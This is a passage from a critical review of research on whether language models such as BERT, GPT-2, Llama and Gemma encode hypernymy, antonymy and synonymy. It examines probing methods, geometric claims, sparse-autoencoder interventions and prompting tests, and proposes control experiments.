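Older studies often report higher scores, largely because of their designs. In *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) took words from the definitions in WordNet and trained a nonlinear probe to recognise hypernyms. The probe reduced the dimensionality of each word's vector, concatenated the two vectors and passed them through an MLP. The F1 scores were 0.77 to 0.79 for static embeddings and 0.79 to 0.84 for language models, including BERT and GPT-2.

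The paper does not describe a split that keeps lemmas in the training set out of the test set, so the probe may have learned which words tend to be hypernyms. The small advantage over static embeddings also suggests that much of the score did not depend on context. In the larger version of GPT-2, the best single layer was the 13th of 49, which supports the worry about relying on final layers.

Aspillaga and colleagues then used the probe's answers to rebuild a part of WordNet with 46 concepts, and counted the edits needed to turn the rebuilt tree into the real one. BERT's tree needed an average of 49 edits and word2vec's needed 59, so even the best tree needed more edits than it had concepts. A probe can do well on a balanced set of pairs and still produce a poor hierarchy, because a real hierarchy has far more unrelated pairs than related ones, and the probe can add a false link for any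 unrelated pair.

Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, used a classifier with no weights to train. It concatenated BERT's activations for two words, found the most similar pair in the training data, and copied that pair's label. It was 72.6% accurate on an equal mix of hypernym pairs and unrelated pairs.

Lin and Ng also tested chains of three words, A, B and C, in which A is a kind of B and B is a kind of C. The classifier accepted the link from A to C in 66.2% of all chains, and in 82.4% of those where it had accepted both shorter links. A consistent system would score 100% on the latter, so they concluded that BERT does not fully respect transitivity.

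But the increase is not good evidence of partial transitivity either. The square of the distance between two concatenated pairs is

|x − xₛ|² + |y − yₛ|²

where x and y are the new words and xₛ and yₛ are the training words. The classifier tends to accept a pair if its first word resembles a typical hyponym and its second word resembles a typical hypernym. If it accepts A–B, then A probably looks like a hyponym, and if it accepts B–C, then C probably looks like a hypernym. It is then more likely to accept A–C even if it has learned nothing about chains. The training data also contained indirect pairs, unlike the training data of Cao and colleagues, which may be why accuracy hardly changed between one link and four.

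Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, found stronger evidence of hierarchy using a linear map. According to Cao and colleagues, the map could accurately predict a word's depth in WordNet, and the distance between two words, from only about twenty dimensions of BERT's activations. However, the paired words occurred in the same sentence, so BERT could have related them before the probe was applied. Depth is also a property of a single word, so predicting it supports only the idea of a scale of generality.

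Garcia (2021), in *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context*, tested synonymy by comparing distances, without training a probe. In one example, *coach*, *bus* and *bicycle* each completed the sentence "we're going to the airport by …", and the test was whether *coach* was closer to *bus* than to *bicycle*. BERT passed in fewer than half of such cases, while static embeddings passed in more than half. One likely reason is that BERT's activation for a word includes information from the sentence, which was the same for all three words. The test is therefore particularly difficult for contextual activations, and a probe might still find synonymy in a part of the activation that the sentence affects less.

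In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) gave each word a single vector to avoid the influence of any particular sentence, then used a neural network to classify the relation between two such vectors. Like a static embedding, a single vector merges the senses of a word like *board*. When Ravichander and colleagues tested their probe on pairs of new words, it scored only slightly above chance.

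### Hypernyms as right angles

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach. It starts from what a representation of a general concept should do, and derives how it should relate to the representations of more specific concepts. It applies this to the output vectors of the vocabulary. A transformer stores an output vector, g(y), for each token y. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of its final activation h with every output vector and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function. Each token's output vector is the same in every context.

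Suppose that adding a vector **a** to h makes the model more likely to produce an animal word. This multiplies the odds of *dog* against *parrot* by

exp(**a**·(g(dog) − g(parrot)))

If **a** represents "animal" and nothing more specific, it should not favour dogs over parrots. The factor must then be 1, so **a** is at right angles to the difference between the two words, and all animal words have the same dot product with **a**. Park and colleagues prove a similar result for whole categories. If **m** is the vector for "mammal", then

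**a**·(**m** − **a**) = 0

In other words, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus something at right angles to it.

They tested this on Gemma-2B, using 593 noun categories from WordNet that each had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They first whitened the output vectors, shifting and rescaling them so that the vocabulary as a whole has the same spread in every direction. They then estimated a vector for each category from some of its words, using a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard way of finding a direction that separates groups. The method therefore involves fitting, but it does not train a classifier on word pairs.

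For most categories, the other words of the category had projections close to 1 on the estimated vector, while random words had projections close to 0. Shuffling the output vectors among the words removed this pattern. This is good evidence that the output vectors contain information about category membership. But it amounts to a separate detector for each category, much like the nine that could explain Ravichander and colleagues' results. The right angles are supposed to show a more general pattern that links every hyponym to its hypernym.

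### Nonsense categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles would appear anyway. They found similar patterns with five nonsense categories of about 100 random things each, and also when they replaced the model's output vectors with random ones.

To see why, suppose that whitening made all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, with length 1. Take any category of n words and let **s** be the average of their vectors. Choose any k of those words and let **t** be the average of these. Each of the k shared words contributes 1/n × 1/k to the dot product, so

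**s**·**t** = k × 1/(nk) = 1/n

**s**·**s** = n × 1/n² = 1/n

and therefore **s**·(**t** − **s**) = 0. The right angle appears for *any* category and any part of it, whatever the words mean. (Golechha and colleagues use sums of word vectors in their own small example, for which this equation fails, but Park's definition of a category vector gives averages.)

A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its word vectors can't all be perpendicular. But random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors typically differs from zero by about 0.02.

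Park replied on the forum LessWrong with further controls. In one, the researchers paired each category with a random parent instead of its real one, and the right angles disappeared. Park took this as evidence that high dimensions alone do not produce them. But this control is weaker than it looks, because random parents would fail the test even in a space without any meaning. If **s** and **t** are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between **t** − **s** and **s** is about −0.71, because **t** − **s** includes −**s**.

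In another control, shuffled output vectors still gave right angles, as the calculation above predicts, because the smaller category's words all belong to the larger one. The researchers then removed this overlap by estimating the two vectors from different words. The right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This is a much better test, and it shows that the result depends on what Gemma learned about the words.

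It is less clear that the right angles add anything to the detectors. The equation **a**·(**m** − **a**) = 0 is the same as

**a**·**m** / **a**·**a** = 1

If **m** is roughly the average of some mammal words, this means that mammal words have an average projection of 1 on the "animal" vector, which the test on held-out words had already shown. So Park and colleagues' surviving result supports the claim that a linear classifier can decode many categories from single words, but it does not show that the model also has a general representation of "kind of".

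In the same exchange, Golechha and colleagues reported that *joy* and *sadness* looked perpendicular, and argued that opposites should point in opposite directions. Park answered that their plot did not use a vector for *joy*, and calculated a cosine of 0.22 between the two categories. A positive value is unsurprising, since joy and sadness are both emotions.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains the hierarchy more simply. It derives an approximate version of the pattern from how often words appear near each other, without assuming that the model needs to control concepts independently. If this is right, the geometry reflects the model's training text, and finding it is little evidence that the model uses it to recognise hypernyms. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that Park's method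 works only for single-token concepts, so it can't handle *Babe Ruth* as a kind of baseball player.

### Parts, wholes and analogies

If the part–whole relation had a single direction in vector space, the vector from *wheel* to *car* would be roughly parallel to the vector from *branch* to *tree*. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The Quasi-Semantic Competence of LLMs*, looked for such a direction in the input and output vectors of Llama 2 7B, using about 1,000 part–whole pairs. According to Cao and colleagues, Proietti and Lenci found one only within particular categories, such as vehicles and mammals. A probe trained on vehicle parts could therefore score well on new vehicle parts without learning what vehicle parts and mammal parts have in common.

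Word pairs could share another kind of pattern without sharing a direction. Cao and colleagues' bilinear probe lets the step from the first word to the second depend on the first word, and holonymy was Llama's best relation in their experiment. But their lemma-disjoint split did not separate categories, so the probe could have trained on some body parts and been tested on others. Holding out whole categories would show whether the probe had learned anything more general.

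Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, compared how words are arranged in one domain with how they are arranged in another. They found consistent similarities across several models, even between domains that are only weakly related. Their method has no learned parameters, so the similarities can't come from a probe memorising words. But the similarities concern the complex patterns behind analogies, and a match between two whole domains does not show which pairs of words inside them are synonyms or antonyms.

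## Evidence from two words placed in the same prompt

Putting both words in one prompt lets the model compare them. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* describes an earlier use of such prompts, but its method also retrains the model so that similar pairs give similar vectors. Its results therefore don't show what the original model contained. Diera and Scherp kept their models frozen, and their probes on Llama were far more accurate than those in the studies where the model processed each word separately.

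### Accuracy by relation

The three models are Pythia-70M, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. The research group EleutherAI built Pythia-70M for interpretability work. The table gives the share of test pairs in each class that the probe labelled correctly at its best layer. Guessing would score 0.20.

| Relation | Pythia | GPT-2 | Llama | Llama, average of 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
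| Antonym | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Hyponym | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Hypernym | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Synonym | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Diera and Scherp report that the order of difficulty is the same in all three models. This is true at the best layers, but when scores are averaged over Llama's layers, hypernymy is harder than synonymy. They also used the test data to pick the best layer for each class separately, so the five scores may come from different probes.

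The scores do not show how often the probe wrongly labels a pair "antonym". Even if one layer had produced all the Llama scores, the probe's errors on the other four classes would add up to 0.74 of a class. If all those errors were false "antonym" labels, only 57% of its "antonym" labels would be correct. The true figure is probably much higher, but finding it would require a table of which classes the probe confuses.

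The margins of error also look too narrow. Each class has 200 test pairs in three prompts, or 600 test vectors. The paper gives a 95% interval of ±0.03 for hypernymy on Llama, which is about right for 600 independent results. If the probe tends to get all three prompts for a pair right or all three wrong, the interval could be as wide as ±0.06. Antonymy would still be clearly ahead, but the differences between the harder relations are less certain.

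### Clues from the words

Besides the lemma-disjoint split, the paper reports tests with reversed pairs and with new prompts. It does not report a control task, a one-word baseline, a probe on the embedding layer, an untrained model, or separate results by part of speech or prefix. The missing control task matters less than the other omissions, since on this split it would only have measured chance.

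Nouns make up 66% of the dataset, verbs 23% and adjectives 11%, but the paper does not break this down by relation. The proportions cannot be the same for every relation, because WordNet gives hypernyms only for nouns and verbs. If the percentages count pairs, there are about 550 adjective pairs. Even if all of these were antonyms, about 450 of the 1,000 antonym pairs would be nouns or verbs. Only 2% of antonyms were mislabelled overall, so the probe must have labelled roughly 95% or more of those 450 correctly. Detecting adjectives could therefore explain at most about half of the antonymy score.

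Prefixes could explain some of the rest. The National Library of Medicine's *Antonym Growth Report* lists prefixes as the source of 39.5% of the 13,076 antonym entries in the library's 2025 lexicon. The share in WordNet may be quite different, but pairs such as *tie* and *untie* are common enough there to need checking.

A one-word baseline would test whether a probe can classify pairs from the individual words, without using the relation between them. The researchers drew 5,000 pairs from a dictionary of more than 100,000 words, so most words probably occur in only one pair. If so, the classes contain largely different words, and a probe can learn what kind of word tends to have an antonym. Words drawn at random from a dictionary are also often rare, which might help the probe recognise unrelated pairs.

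Diera and Scherp could have measured such clues with little extra work by probing the embedding layer, which they had already extracted for another test. Probing a Llama model with trained embeddings but otherwise random weights would test whether randomly mixing information from the two words is enough to help the probe.

Putting both words in one prompt also gives the probe a clue that it lacks when the words are presented separately. *Cold* is a likely next word after "hot and", and Llama's activation at *cold* may reflect how expected it was. Cao and colleagues found in their study of co-occurrence that antonyms also tend to appear in a preferred order. A researcher could therefore reverse the antonym pairs and see whether accuracy falls for the unusual order. A researcher could also train a classifier on only the probability that Llama gave the second word after reading the first. If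 that probability alone separates antonyms from synonyms, the probe may be detecting familiar phrases.

### Reversing the pairs

Diera and Scherp reversed the hypernym, hyponym and unrelated pairs and changed the correct labels to match. The table gives accuracy in the original order, then in the reversed order.

| Original class | Pythia | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | 0.69, 0.60 | 0.71, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |
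| Hyponym | 0.67, 0.43 | 0.74, 0.45 | 0.89, 0.65 |
| Unrelated | 0.67, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.71 | 0.91, 0.91 |

The scores in the original order are mostly higher than in the first table, presumably because this test has fewer classes.

A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer for a pair in either order, so its two accuracies on hypernym pairs could add up to at most 1. On Llama they add up to 1.69. If both come from the same layer, the probe got at least 69% of hypernym pairs and at least 54% of hyponym pairs right in both orders. The bilinear probe of Cao and colleagues, which had to choose among seven classes, scored 25% for hypernyms. The average of the stored vectors contains almost no information about order, so Llama's layers must have added that information.

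But this does not show that Llama matched the two words. Its layers may only mark each word as first or second, and the probe can then combine evidence that the first word is specific with evidence that the second is general. Such a probe would pass the reversal test and still accept *robin* and *tool* as a hypernym pair. Diera and Scherp did not test such mismatched pairs.

The paper concludes from the table that the models favour hypernymy, because reversing hypernym pairs causes a drop of only 0.07 on Llama, while reversing hyponym pairs causes a drop of 0.24. I think this result shows the opposite.

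The correct answer for a reversed hyponym pair is "hypernym", so the 0.65 accuracy on these pairs reflects a failure to recognise hypernymy. When the correct answer is "hypernym", accuracy falls from 0.88 on pairs in their original order to 0.65 on reversed pairs. When it is "hyponym", accuracy falls from 0.89 to 0.81. The paper's examples are inconsistent about which order counts as hypernymy, but this does not affect the comparison. The two classes also contain different words, so part of either drop may come from the sampling. Training and testing on every pair in both orders would remove that problem.

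### New wording

Diera and Scherp trained the probes on three prompts: "The word A relates to B", "A and B are connected" and "Consider A and B together". They then tested the Llama probes on "A occurs with B" and on the bare pair "A B". The figures are averages over the relations.

| Prompt | Average of all layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| "A occurs with B" | 0.47 | 0.92 |
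| "A B" | 0.55 | 0.74 |

They infer that the information survives a change of wording and only the probe's calibration suffers. This could well be right. Suppose the new prompt adds the same vector δ to the activation of every pair. The score of class k then changes by w_k·δ for every pair. One class's score may rise so much relative to the others that the probe predicts that class for most pairs, even though the classes are as easy to separate as before.

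A researcher can check whether a probe loses accuracy on a new prompt because the average activation has shifted. This involves subtracting the new prompt's average activation from each of its vectors, and the old prompts' average from the training vectors, which requires no labels. If accuracy recovers, the shift caused the drop. If it doesn't, the researcher can train a new probe on the new prompt to see whether the relation is still decodable along another direction.

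The best-layer scores are weaker evidence. For "A occurs with B", the best layer reached 0.92 while the other 31 averaged about 0.46. A layer chosen in advance would probably have scored much lower. The paper also does not explain why the best score is higher than the score on the training prompts.

### Why cosine similarity collapses

Diera and Scherp also compared the vectors of word pairs by cosine similarity, without the prompts. In the middle layers of GPT-2 and Llama, synonym pairs were almost as similar to antonym pairs as to other synonym pairs, and all the similarities were close to 1. They write that closeness in these layers "erases lexical contrasts".

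Two vectors can have a high cosine and still differ in a way that a linear probe can detect. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first number, but a linear probe can separate them perfectly using the second. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), changes the cosine to −1. Before training their probes, the researchers rescaled each number by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes this kind of shared component. Computing the cosines after the same rescaling would make the two tests comparable.

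Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found another reason to distrust similarity between averaged activations. They compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that shared many of its words but had a different meaning. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the sentence with shared words was often closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and these errors occurred at every depth.

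### Claims about layers

Diera and Scherp conclude that evidence for the relations concentrates in the middle layers. They rely partly on a "centre of mass", which is the average layer number weighted by the probe's accuracy a_l at each layer l:

centre of mass = Σ l·a_l / Σ a_l

They divide the centre of mass by the highest layer number, so it runs from 0 to 1. All their values are near 0.5, but a probe that guessed at every layer would also have a centre of mass of exactly 0.5. Even if accuracy were 0.50 in the first 16 layers of Llama and 1.00 in the last 16, the centre of mass would be only 0.59. The measure therefore cannot distinguish a peak in the middle from a flat profile.

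The profiles look fairly flat across layers. Pythia averages 0.65 for antonymy over its six layers and its best layer scores 0.68, so no layer can be much below 0.45. One layer of processing is therefore enough to take the probe well above chance. The researchers stress that the location of the peak is very uncertain, and they find no separate "relation layers".

A flat profile could also come from properties of single words. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear classifiers on 25 models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In English, the classifiers identified grammatical form, such as past tense or plural, with an accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 at nearly every layer. Their accuracy at identifying the word's dictionary form started between 0.8 and 1.0 and declined with depth. Rizwan and colleagues instead found that token identity was hardest to decode in the middle layers,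 with accuracy partly recovering in later ones. Researchers don't yet agree on how single-word clues vary with depth, and these clues may explain part of any change in the relation probe's accuracy.

Giving the probe the stored vectors alongside each layer's output, as Hewitt and colleagues do, would help to separate what the layer adds. Diera and Scherp compared the residual stream with the separate outputs of attention and the MLP. The residual stream usually gave the best accuracy, which is unsurprising because it also contains the results of all earlier layers.

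### Sparse autoencoders

The second half of the study tries to find out which parts of an activation the probe depends on. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation, z is the list of feature values and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function f typically sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of z, so that most features are zero for any given input. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the activation. Researchers hope these directions correspond to concepts the model uses.

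In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 such autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each. Diera and Scherp also used ready-made autoencoders, with 32,768 features per layer. They trained a new linear probe on the feature values and ranked the features for each relation by the size of their weights in the probe. For Llama they kept the top 256, less than 1% of the features.

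They then intervened in two ways. Injection puts a relation's top features into the activations of unrelated pairs, and the flip rate is the resulting rise in the share of pairs that the probe assigns to that relation. Ablation sets those features to zero in pairs that have the relation, and the drop rate is the share of pairs that lose their correct label. The margin, which they standardised, is the target relation's score minus the highest score among the other three relations. These are the results for Llama at the layer with the largest effect.

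| Relation | Flip rate | Drop rate | Margin after injection | Margin after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.79 | 0.62 | +1.88 | −0.49 |
| Hyponym | 0.75 | 0.41 | +2.97 | −0.94 |
| Hypernym | 0.69 | 0.35 | +3.07 | −0.18 |
| Synonym | 0.66 | 0.24 | +2.14 | −0.35 |

The effects were much smaller on the other models, with flip rates of at most 0.25 on Pythia and 0.09 on GPT-2. The flip rate also excludes the answer "unrelated", so a pair can count as flipped to "hypernym" even when "unrelated" has the highest score.

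### Why the probe's score has to move

The probe's score for relation t is a sum over features:

s_t = b_t + Σ w_tj z_j

Setting the features in a group S to zero changes it by

−Σ w_tj z_j, summed over the features j in S

The researchers chose the features in S because their weights w_tj are the largest. Removing them must change the score, unless they are all inactive on that input or their contributions cancel out. For a pair that the probe labels correctly, the active features tend to count in favour of the relation, so the score usually falls. These changes can occur even if the model does not use the features, because the calculation does not involve any later layer.

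As a control, Diera and Scherp repeated the interventions with 256 random features and found less than a tenth of the effect. This also follows from the algebra, since 256 features are 1/128 of the list and removing a random group of that size removes 1/128 of the sum on average. The control shows that features with large weights matter more to the probe than ordinary ones, which is why they were chosen.

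The size of the effect still shows that, on Llama, a small part of the list contributes enough to the probe's score to change most of the probe's answers. Diera and Scherp make causal claims only about the probe, not about the words Llama would produce. To test the effect on those words, a researcher has to put the edited activations back into the model and look at its output.

The features may not be the model's own units either. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had part of the network fixed at, or kept close to, random values. On activations from real models, the best partly random version scored 0.69 on a probing test and 0.73 on an editing test, while the fully trained version scored 0.72 on both. In a simulation where the true features were known, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of them, despite reconstructing the data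 fairly well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* raises a similar concern about models with random weights. Repeating the relation experiment with a partly random autoencoder, and on an untrained Llama, would show how much of the effect depends on what the autoencoder and Llama learned in training.

### Is hypernymy stored redundantly?

Injecting hypernymy features worked well, but removing them had only a small effect on the margin. Diera and Scherp conclude that Llama stores hypernymy redundantly across many features and stores hyponymy in a compact group of them.

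The flip and drop rates do not support this contrast. The flip rate exceeds the drop rate by 0.34 for both hypernymy and hyponymy, and by 0.42 for synonymy, the largest gap. The drop rate also includes only pairs that the probe had labelled correctly, so its maximum is lower for relations the probe labels less accurately. If the feature probe was about as accurate as the probe on ordinary activations, ablation made it mislabel 47% of the hypernym pairs and 49% of the hyponym pairs it had labelled correctly.

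The margin fell by much more for hyponym pairs (0.94) than for hypernym pairs (0.18), yet a similar share of each lost their label, so the hyponym pairs probably started with a larger margin. On the smaller models, the drop rate was higher for hyponymy than for hypernymy (0.20 versus 0.14 on Pythia, and 0.14 versus 0.04 on GPT-2), but the paper describes the effects on those models as weak or unstable.

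Redundancy arises in circuits whose components' effects do not simply add up. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider a component C that is active if A *or* B is active. Restoring either one is enough to activate C, but removing only one has no effect because the other remains. If C needs A *and* B, removing either one breaks the circuit, while restoring only one does nothing, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains.

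With a linear score, adding a given amount to a feature raises the score by exactly as much as removing that amount lowers it. Something else must therefore explain why injection moves the hypernymy margin by 3.07 and ablation by only 0.18. The researchers may have injected larger values than they removed, the two figures may use different scales, or a different rival relation may have come second. These explanations don't require a backup mechanism inside Llama.

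The researchers ranked features by w_tj alone, but removing a feature changes the margin by −(w_tj − w_rj)z_j, where r is the closest rival. A feature that supports both hypernymy and its rival can rank high but hardly affect the margin. So another possible explanation for the small effect is that hypernymy shares its features with another relation.

A direct test of redundancy is to delete the top 256 features and train a new probe on the rest. If the new probe matches the original probe's accuracy for hypernymy but not for hyponymy, the remaining features were sufficient only for hypernymy. The original probe cannot show this because it was trained with the deleted features present. Any redundancy found this way might still come from the autoencoder, which can split one direction in the activations into several similar features.

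### Two studies of the same Llama model

Cao and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B, but when they processed the two words separately, they could barely decode antonymy or synonymy (raw F1 of 0.15 for each). The two studies differ in at least eight ways, and a separate experiment could isolate each one.

| Difference | Cao and colleagues | Diera and Scherp | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Each word in its own sentence | Both words in one prompt | Run Diera and Scherp's words in separate prompts, average the results and train the same linear probe |
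| Part of speech | Nouns | Nouns, verbs and adjectives | Score Diera and Scherp's noun pairs separately |
| Word senses | Annotated | Ignored | Use only words with one sense in both datasets |
| Antonym pairs | 125 | 1,000 | Train Diera and Scherp's probe on about 70 antonym pairs |
| Class balance | Antonyms are 3.5% of items | Five equal classes | Retrain Cao and colleagues' probe on equal classes |
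| Layer | Last | Best of 32 | Report both studies at the same layers |
| Probe | Bilinear | Linear | Restrict the bilinear probe to far fewer weights |
| Measure | F1 | Share of each class labelled correctly | Report both measures for both studies |

Some of these can't explain much alone. Suppose a probe finds 98% of antonyms and mislabels 2% of the other items as antonyms. Its F1 score is 0.95 with five equal classes and 0.78 when antonyms are 3.5% of the items. For F1 to fall to 0.15, the probe would have to mislabel 40% of the other items as antonyms, far more than Diera and Scherp's Llama scores suggest. Unequal classes could still lower F1 further by teaching the probe during training to avoid rare labels.

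The choice of layer also seems unlikely to be the main cause, since antonymy averaged 0.91 over all of Llama's layers when both words were in the same prompt. The small number of antonym pairs is a more plausible cause, but a shortage of pairs can't explain the result for synonymy, because Cao and colleagues had 2,496 synonym pairs, more than twice as many as Diera and Scherp.

Shared context is the most interesting explanation, and it would allow both results to be correct. The activations for *hot* in one sentence and *cold* in another may contain little information about whether the words are opposites, while Llama computes the relation when both words are in the same prompt. But clues from familiar phrases also appear only when the words are together, and Diera and Scherp's classes may differ in spelling and part of speech. Even the synonymy score could depend on such clues, because a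 probe that can use them to rule out the other four classes will label the remaining pairs "synonym".

The most useful single experiment would test both datasets with both ways of presenting a pair, using classes of equal size and the same number of training pairs. If accuracy is high for both datasets when the words share a prompt and low for both when they don't, context is responsible. If accuracy is high for Diera and Scherp's pairs either way, their word lists are responsible. In the first case, the researcher could then match antonyms and synonyms by the probability Llama assigns to the second word after the first, and see how far the 0.98 drops.

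## Evidence from the model's own answers

To find out what a model would answer, researchers can skip the probe and ask.

### Testing without a probe

In a fill-in-the-blank test, the researcher gives the model a sentence such as "A robin is a …" and checks whether *bird* is the most probable next word. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists numbered answers and the model outputs a number. A researcher can also compare the probabilities of only a few chosen words, such as *bird* and *tool*.

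Tests based on the model's own answers need no labelled training pairs or extra weights, so their accuracy cannot come from what a probe learned in training. They also work on commercial models whose activations are not public. However, a correct answer may be a memorised phrase, and a wrong one may result from the wording of the prompt, the answer format or the frequency of the words.

A model's output can link wrens to birds even when it gives a wrong word a higher probability. Suppose that after "A wren is a", a model gives *bird* a probability of 0.02 and *tree* 0.03, while after "This is a" it gives them 0.001 and 0.01. Mentioning the wren made *bird* 20 times more probable and *tree* only 3 times more probable. *Tree* still ranks higher because it was more probable to begin with.

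A model can also answer correctly by relying on word frequency. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) studies tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In its datasets, the second sentence tends to contain more hypernyms when it follows from the first, and these more general words are often common. Llama 3 8B scored 74.0 on items where frequency pointed to the right answer and 61.7 where it pointed to the wrong one. Fine-tuning on one set of examples raised the first score to 85.2 but the second only to 62.5.

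### Early tests on BERT

In 2020, Allyson Ettinger tested BERT on 18 nouns with sentences such as "A robin is a …". The expected category was BERT's first choice for about 40% of the nouns and among its top five for all 18. When Ravichander and colleagues extended the test to 576 nouns, these figures fell to 23% and 49%. In a sample of 50 misses, 14% were valid hypernyms that the test did not accept, and another 10% made a true sentence by repeating the noun ("A yacht is a yacht").

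They therefore also limited the choice to the nine categories from their probing experiment, and asked each question in both the singular and the plural ("Robins are …"). The table compares BERT with two baselines. One picks the category whose word2vec vector is closest to the noun's. The other gives BERT only the noun and a blank. Always choosing the most common category would score 22.9%.

| Question | BERT, full sentence | word2vec, closest category | BERT, noun and blank only |
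|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 67.5% | 60.6% | 30.6% |
| Plural | 44.1% | 54.7% | 39.8% |
| Both correct | 36.6% | 43.8% | 20.7% |

If BERT's singular and plural answers had been unrelated, both would have been correct for about 30% of the nouns, so the observed 36.6% is only a little higher. Even for *car*, BERT ranked "cars are trees" above "cars are vehicles". Ravichander and colleagues conclude that success on the singular questions does not reflect systematic knowledge of hypernymy. The word2vec column supports this conclusion, since a simple similarity measure was more consistent than BERT.

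However, part of the gap between singular and plural prompts may come from the choice of *a* or *an*. The singular prompts used the article that fitted the correct answer, as in "A bumblebee is an …". *Insect* is the only one of the nine categories that starts with a vowel, so *an* revealed the answer, a clue the plural prompts lacked.

BERT was also right more often (78%) for pairs that occur in Wikipedia in the form "[noun] is a [category]". This suggests that it was partly recalling sentences, although such pairs may simply be easier. *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting* (Hanna and Mareček, 2021) recounts Ettinger's finding that BERT gave the same three words, *hammer*, *tool* and *weapon*, for "A hammer is a …" and "A hammer is not a …". This result is harder to reconcile with an understanding of the sentence.

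### How much the wording matters

Hanna and Mareček tested BERT with different prompts on 863 nouns and their 25 hypernyms. The table shows how often BERT's first choice was the expected hypernym, both with and without the noun itself allowed as an answer.

| Prompt | First choice | Noun itself excluded |
|---|---|---|
| An apple is a type of … | 16.2% | 31.4% |
| An apple is a … | 30.3% | 38.7% |
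| My favorite … is an apple | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| a …, such as an apple | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| An apple is a …. So is a pear. | 51.7% | 57.4% |

The same model scored three times as high on the same words with the last prompt as with the first. The "type of" prompt states the relation most clearly but did worst, possibly because the phrase is less common in BERT's training text. For the colour *mauve*, this prompt produced *wine*, *coffee* and *grape*, which are things that can be mauve. The last prompt provides extra information, since it includes a second noun that the researchers knew had the same hypernym. When they chose that noun automatically by similarity, the score fell from 51.7% to 41.2%.

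A low score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the relation. Trying several prompts and reporting the best score uses the test labels, but it allows much less memorisation than training a probe. Choosing among ten prompts can extract at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information from the labels.

### Comparing models with people

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough comparison of models with people in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*. They wrote 40 prompts for six relations (the four in this report, plus part–whole in both directions) and combined them with about 1,260 nouns to make 10,507 questions. They put these questions to 48 people and six models (two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 3).

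The study used five measures. *Soundness* is how often the first answer is correct, and *completeness* is the share of all correct answers found. *Symmetry*, which applies to synonyms and antonyms, measures whether each word in a pair elicits the other. *Prototypicality* compares the model's ranking of answers with people's. *Distinguishability* measures whether words with the requested relation rank above words with a different relation.

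| Measure | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness, antonyms | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Soundness, other relations | 0.54 to 0.75 | mostly about 0.30 |
| Symmetry, antonyms | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Symmetry, synonyms | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Relation pairs told apart, out of 30 | 21.3 | 12.3 |

Models did best on antonyms by every measure, but they also gave antonyms when the prompt asked for something else. Given "an answer is similar to", five of the six models put *question* first, while people gave *response*, *reply* and *solution*. The researchers call this an antonymy bias and suggest that it arises because antonyms often occur together in text. If so, a high antonymy score partly reflects a general tendency to produce a word's opposite. The frequency of individual words explained little of the scores, with median correlations below 0.30.

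The gap between people and models is probably smaller than these figures. The participants were told to answer with nouns, but the models only continued a sentence. For the prompt about *answer*, the two Llama models' second choices were *in* and *but*, which are reasonable continuations but count as errors. The scores are also averages over all prompts, including awkward ones such as "a wall belongs to constituents of". With its best prompt, Llama 3 8B reached 0.86 on antonyms, close to the human average of 0.90, and Llama 3 70B reached 0.65 on synonyms. People might also do better on their best prompts, so the fairest comparison would use the same few clear prompts for both.

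### Current models

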